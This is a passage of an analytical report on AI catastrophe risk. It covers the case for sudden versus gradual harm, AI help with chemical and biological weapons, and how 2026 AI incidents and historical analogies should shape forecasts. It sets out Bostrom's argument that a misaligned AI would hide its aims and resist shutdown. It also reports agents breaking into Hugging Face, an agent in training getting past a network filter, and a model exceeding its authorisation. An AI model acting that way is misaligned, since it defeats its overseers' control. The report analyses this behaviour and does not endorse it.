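This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but the machine-breakers lost. The British government sent soldiers against them and hanged some, and the machines stayed in use. Resistance makes the course of events less smooth but doesn't necessarily change the outcome.

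Jedlička's more original point is that the expectation of advanced AI could cause sudden harm before the AI exists. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls a break of this kind a social singularity. For example, a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres first. Slow progress in AI would then end in war, whether or not the expectation was correct.

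### The case for no second chance

A slow catastrophe can happen only if a fast one doesn't happen first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi accepts gradual disempowerment as the baseline if people manage to align AI and "nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". But he thinks things could go wrong much sooner if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

Kasirzadeh sets out the reasoning behind the decisive hypothesis, which she draws mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With the step that makes the catastrophe sudden added at the end, it runs as follows:

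1. An AI system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop people from interfering and to take what they need to live. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can turn it off.
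4. Such a system would be capable enough to succeed, and would do best to behave well until it could.

With the fourth step, people would get no warning and no second chance. They would see steady improvement and good behaviour up to the day of the attack. Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, makes suddenness part of his definition by requiring a true existential catastrophe to be a "single decisive event".

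The argument holds only if every earlier, weaker system either lacks such aims or hides them successfully. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hid very little, which suggests that clumsy attempts might come before competent ones. But a clumsy attempt is useful as a warning only if people recognise it and change what they are doing, and a developer may fix only the fault that exposed it.

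Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a rogue system. Society usually allows an innovation and fixes its problems as they appear. He accepts that this works for thousands of technologies, with asbestos and leaded petrol among the hard cases, and he expects it to work for AI in the short term. In the longer term, he thinks superintelligence could produce dangerous technologies faster than institutions can adapt. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, and reasoning about AI from chemistry could mislead in the same way.

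Experts take both sudden and gradual harm seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest chance was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. Of these, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, could cause harm suddenly, while environmental damage, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power would mostly cause it slowly.

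These are averages of personal beliefs, and "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at only about 3%.

### What is known about AI as an aid to weapons

A person who uses AI to make a chemical or biological weapon could cause sudden harm without any superintelligence. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described the best-known demonstration in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They took a program that helped design medicines by avoiding poisonous molecules and made it favour them instead. According to Asimov Press, the program took six hours to propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted could serve as chemical weapons. Some were known nerve agents,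 and others were new.

All of this happened inside a computer. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that such programs are open to misuse and says everyone in the field already knew it. But he thinks the chance that an AI-designed agent will ever threaten anybody is very low. Predicting that a molecule is poisonous does little to establish whether someone could make it in quantity, store it or use it. Attackers also have little need for new poisons when the old ones are deadly enough. He concedes that certain kinds of new agent would interest them, but says the programs of the time didn't help with those. He worries most that alarming headlines will lead to rules that hold up medical research without stopping determined attackers.

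The history of mustard gas supports him on the main point, since chemists had it for decades before any army wanted it. But his reply is about programs that propose molecules, and a language model might help with the practical work he considers the real obstacle.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use AI, in the form of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

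Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

However, with only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results lean towards a modest benefit. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

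When so few people finish, a modest gain at each step hardly changes how many do. In the 20-step example, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the chance of completion only from about 0.1% to 1%. The low completion rates are therefore reassuring about the summer of 2025, but much less so about what happens if the help keeps improving.

The participants found the models less useful than they had hoped. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on the task that required design, and participants had trouble spotting them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the eight weeks.

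The models in the trial are now old. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing help to skilled groups, so its finding doesn't contradict a trial of novices, but it does mean that the trial doesn't show current models are safe.

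### Warning shots in chemistry

Many people who expect gradual progress also expect a warning shot to frighten everyone into acting in time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Asimov Press, suggested that the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 may have been a good thing, because the alarm kept people from something much worse, such as Chernobyl. But the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded seven years later, which suggests that a warning may help only those who think it applies to them.

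The same thing happened with fertiliser. In July 1921 workers at Kriewald, in Upper Silesia, used explosives to loosen ammonium nitrate that had set hard in railway wagons, and 19 people died. At Oppau, BASF's workers continued to blast a different mixture, which the company considered safe, until it exploded eight weeks after the Kriewald accident.

Other chemical disasters did lead to controls, at very different speeds:

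| Event | Control that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A poisonous liquid medicine kills over 100 Americans, autumn 1937 | US law requiring safety evidence before sale, June 1938 | Under a year |
| Gas leak at Bhopal, India, kills thousands, December 1984 | US law on chemical emergency plans and public disclosure, October 1986 | Under 2 years |
| Scientists report the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Over 2 years |
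| Dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, July 1976 | European directive on major accidents, June 1982 | 6 years |
| Chlorine attack at Ypres, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, banning use only, June 1925 | 10 years |
| Refinery deaths from leaded petrol, October 1924 | US phase-out, from the 1970s | About 50 years |

The drug law came quickest because Congress had been debating one since 1933 and had a bill ready when the poisonings made it popular. The ozone treaty was easier to reach because few companies made the gases, and those companies expected to sell substitutes. Action on lead took longest, partly because its maker could dispute a harm that nobody could see.

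The table leaves out disasters that changed little. Stored ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people, but more than ten years later the US Environmental Protection Agency still had not added ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals that its main accident-prevention rule covers. Even the successful responses came after the harm, so none of them would have helped if the first accident had been too severe to recover from.

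People sometimes act before any accident. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which some scientists believe would escape the body's defences and spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards creating them published a warning and gave up the work. It helped that nobody had built one and no company depended on the research for its income, whereas advanced AI has already been built and there are companies that depend on it for their income.

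### How companies and governments responded in 2026

Whether the incidents of July 2026 were warning shots depends on what comes later, but companies treated them as warnings. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find out that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It then put the training that prepares its latest models for release on hold for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had already stopped its cyber evaluations. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

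OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to other incidents from the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

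OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

The companies gave something up by pausing, and Anthropic did more than its policy required. In February it had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). So the incidents seem to have changed what the companies did, though the second pause shows that the first had not solved the problem.

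The maker of leaded petrol similarly suspended sales in May 1925. It resumed them in 1926, after the government's committee had reported but before anyone had studied the harm that builds up slowly. An AI company that pauses after a break-in will look for ways to prevent another, and it may learn little about harms that no alarm detects.

Governments also moved quickly, though without binding rules. On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,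 to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China had also announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

The accord took eighty days, less time than any of the chemical controls in the table, but it is voluntary, while most of those were laws or treaties. The Hague declaration against gas shells was also a promise, with no inspectors, and it failed in the first large war. The accord does call for an outside auditor, but how useful that is will depend on whether the auditor can publish a bad finding or hold up a release.

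## Whether historical analogies should change anyone's estimate

Comparing the White House accord with the Hague declaration makes the accord look weak, since armies were using gas within sixteen years of that promise. A supporter of the accord could instead point to 1974, when leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments until they had worked out safety rules, and their colleagues largely complied. Both comparisons are fair, but someone who hears only one may be misled about how well voluntary promises work.

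### Experiments on metaphor

The best-known experiments on this are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group suggested more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mostly wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and poor schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

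In a second experiment, with 253 adults, changing a single word had nearly the same effect (71% and 54%). The word's position also mattered. When it came at the start of the passage, 40% of beast readers and 22% of virus readers chose to investigate the police or prisons. When it came at the end, the figures were 31% and 36%, which is no real difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next.

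Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They ran four experiments with 1,790 people and added a version that called crime a "problem". In the largest experiment, people's preferences could range from 0 (only social reform) to 2 (only enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views before they read the passage, readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they got, presumably because they had just read that crime was soaring.

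Other studies did find an effect. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported that general opinion about crime had shifted but that the metaphors still had some influence. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) also found an effect. Its participants wrote their own proposals, whereas Steen and colleagues had people rank five listed policies, so a metaphor may affect what comes to mind more than what people pick from a list. That can't fully explain the different results, because *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the 2013 study that Steen and colleagues were following up, reported an effect with listed options.

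The nearest equivalent for AI is an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying that nobody fully understands how they "think", while others made the same points in mechanical language. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible when AI does harm and whether people could lose control of it. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

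A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, a very strong result. They also seemed less confident in safety testing, but the testing questions differed before and after, which may explain part of the change. Even these articles did not clearly change people's views about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than wording. Their experiment can't show how much the nuclear comparison contributed, because the articles also contained arguments.

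These experiments suggest that a passing metaphor has a small or unreliable effect on ordinary readers, which is some reassurance about newspaper headlines. But none of them tested a historical analogy, and officials who have reasoned from the same precedent for years may be affected much more.

### Korea, Munich and the war in Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used government records and interviews to study how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 whether to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam. They often reasoned from the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War, and France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

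Khong argues that the analogies help to explain which of several options Johnson chose, contrary to the sceptical view that leaders make up their minds first and look for a precedent afterwards. Munich could justify fighting but gave no reason for restraint. Johnson's advisers inferred from Korea that the United States could stop a communist advance, but also that China might enter the war if the Americans went too far, as it had in 1950. This fits the decision to send troops to the South and increase the bombing of the North gradually.

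George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, thought the French defeat in Vietnam was a better guide than the Korean War. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a fairly stable government to support and an obvious invasion to repel, but in Vietnam it had none of these. His colleagues replied that America was not France, and kept to their plans. Khong found that the policymakers tended to choose precedents for their surface similarities and to keep them even when someone pointed out differences.

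Ball's list of differences was more useful than his rival analogy, because his colleagues could check each item without deciding which war Vietnam resembled.

### How many analogies there are to choose from

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI. He groups them by subject: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, and what side effects it has. His list includes a weapon and a pollutant, but not alchemy.

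Maas argues that such comparisons affect policy at every stage, from what engineers try to build to how judges read the law. For example, artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the programs to an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. These comparisons suggest opposite answers to whether the companies broke copyright law, but each depends on a claim about what the program stores, which an expert can investigate directly.

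Many of the other popular comparisons also fit in one respect and fail in another:

| AI compared with | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly every industry can use it | Current from any power station is the same, but two AI models may give different diagnoses |
| The Industrial Revolution | Owners may gain long before workers do | Machines then mainly replaced muscle |
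| Climate change | Each country is tempted to leave the effort to others | Scientists agree much more about the climate, which also changes more slowly |
| Nuclear fission | A few suppliers control an essential ingredient | Fission's first big use was military, while private companies lead AI |
| Aliens | It may solve problems in ways people find strange | People build it, train it on human writing and can alter it |
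| The brain | Larger networks tend to do better | A company can copy a model as often as it likes |

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) recommends combining several comparisons: nuclear technology for the risks, the Industrial Revolution for the economic changes, and earlier computing for the continuity. This makes it harder to overlook something but leaves open how much weight each comparison should get. Makrehchi's conclusion that AI is both evolutionary and revolutionary would fit almost any future. His five tests are more useful because AI could fail them. One is whether simple trends keep predicting how well new models perform, and another is whether audits reduce harm faster than new harms appear.

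### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

Researchers have examined the comparison with nuclear technology more thoroughly than any comparison with chemistry. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear case, engaged properly with nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations.

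The works cover the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons has three main functions that don't require the two to be closely alike.

Historical analogies supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the idea of nuclear deterrence when they proposed that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Another group combined a model of arms races with a model of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner. The Cold War helped someone think of this finding, but accepting it doesn't depend on the comparison with the Cold War.

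In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of the works Hatz reviews, it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty that made the current lead of American companies permanent might fail for the same reason.

The nuclear analogy also widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Serious officials once considered giving up a national monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, so it isn't absurd to propose international control of AI chips.

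These are good reasons to study nuclear history. But Hatz reviewed only authors who found the comparison worth using, so her review can't show how often it misleads people, and she didn't test whether the resulting advice was good. She reports that these authors admit that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, that the records may be biased, and that there is only one nuclear age to learn from. She adds that AI changes so fast that the most relevant comparison may be out of date before researchers finish studying it.

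The history behind an analogy may also be wrong. People who want AI companies to be more secretive sometimes cite Leo Szilárd, who persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. In the popular account, this led German scientists to reject graphite for their reactor and rely on scarce heavy water. But the historian Mark Walker found in German records that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle had realised impurities were spoiling the German measurements and had told the army how to make purer graphite. The army chose heavy water mainly because of cost. Secrecy may still be wise for AI, but this story is poor evidence for it.

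### When counting cases works better

Forecasters can avoid relying on one memorable precedent by looking at how a whole class of similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described working with a team in Israel on a school textbook that they expected to finish in about two years. He asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he made his own estimate of about two years, but hadn't thought to use it. The book took another eight years.

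Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues later applied the same idea to construction. In a study of 258 transport projects, they found that railways cost on average 45% more than planned. A planner can correct for this by adding a margin based on past overruns. The correction works because many finished projects have recorded costs, and new projects tend to overrun for much the same reasons.

A base rate is less useful when the forecaster knows something decisive about the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. Meehl also warned that experts claim to have found such exceptions far too often.

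Forecasts of AI adoption can make some use of base rates, since economists have measured how fast many past technologies spread. Forecasts of extinction can't use them in the same way. The recorded rate of extinction from past technologies is zero, but nobody would be left to record any other rate.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a method that falls between counting cases and picking one. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute and a takeover bid. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed every similar case they could think of, rated its similarity and recorded how it ended. Green and Armstrong used a fixed rule to turn those lists into forecasts, and 46% were right. Among experts who thought of at least two cases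 and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of the forecasts were right, though those experts may have been better forecasters anyway.

Analogies can improve a forecast if people collect several and write down how each turned out before drawing a conclusion. This is easier for pay disputes, which are common, than for superintelligence, because nobody has direct experience of a case much like it.

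### How far one analogy should move an estimate

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that AI is like mustard gas. Somebody would probably have made this comparison whether or not a catastrophe was coming, because there is a whole history of technology to choose from. Hearing it therefore multiplies her odds by something close to 1, and she should stay at about 10%. But the comparison might lead her to look into something specific, such as whether defences against AI-assisted attacks are keeping up. If she finds evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, her odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. That change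 comes from the evidence, although she might not have looked for it without the analogy.

A single past case is also weak evidence about how often something happens. A forecaster who has no idea how often governments ban a dreaded technology might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If he then learns of one case, which ended in a ban, his best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but his 90% range still runs from 22% to 97%. The same case does refute the claim that governments never ban such technologies.

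Analogies also expose assumptions. Someone who says AI chips are like uranium has to explain what happens when a finished model is copied, because uranium can't be copied. Barnett prefers direct arguments about how AI systems work, but a comparison like this can show people which of those arguments they need to make.

### Testing "AI will be banned within a decade, as gas was"

A short procedure can make use of these strengths:

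1. State the inferred feature precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Find the mechanism that produced it in the source, and check whether AI has the same mechanism.
3. Look for a source that implies the opposite, and ask what explains the difference.

The claim that AI will be banned within a decade, as gas was, doesn't specify what kind of ban or AI it means. Hardly anyone expects governments to ban translation software, so this report assumes the claim is about superintelligence. A precise version is that by October 2036 a treaty against building superintelligence will be in force and both the United States and China will have joined. The decade probably comes from the Geneva Protocol, which followed the first big chlorine attack by ten years but banned only the use of gas. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover making it, and the history of gas doesn't support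 the 2036 date because the treaty against making and keeping gas opened for signature 78 years after that attack.

Public horror may have been one reason governments gave up gas. Maas cites research suggesting that vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines more than the campaign against "killer robots". Superintelligence has no victims whose injuries campaigners could describe, so horror would probably have less effect unless a disaster came first.

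Gas was also of limited use against a well-equipped enemy, whereas governments expect a great deal from advanced AI. Inspectors could check that countries were destroying their gas, but many of the writers Hatz reviews doubt that anyone could check AI software as effectively. One argues that inspectors could succeed by focusing on chips. A treaty would also need a definition that stayed useful. In the 1990s the United States set export limits for "high-performance computers" that made far too little allowance for changes in the technology, and a limit on AI training could go out of date in the same way.

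Nuclear weapons are the obvious source that implies the opposite. They caused at least as much horror as gas, and the countries that rely on them have kept them. Other weapons treaties help to explain the difference:

| Treaty against | Opened or adopted | Have the United States, Russia and China all joined? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 1993 | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Yes |
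| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | None of the three |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | None of the three |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | None of the three |

All three powers joined half of these treaties, but 50% would be far too high as a base rate for superintelligence. The table includes only weapons that got a treaty, so it leaves out aircraft, submarines and other weapons that governments declined to ban. Joining also didn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

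The major powers mostly joined weapons treaties when they expected little military benefit from the weapon, and stayed out when their armed forces wanted to keep it. On that pattern, a treaty against building superintelligence looks unlikely by 2036, with perhaps a one in ten chance. That estimate is a rough judgement about what American and Chinese leaders want, and owes very little to the history of poison gas. It should rise if those leaders come to believe that they couldn't control a superintelligence, or if engineers find a reliable way to check what a data centre is training.

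A narrower ban, for example on AI systems designed to create new diseases, has a better chance. Governments have already renounced biological weapons, and few would admit to wanting a system that designs them. Inspectors would still have to tell such a system apart from one that designs vaccines.
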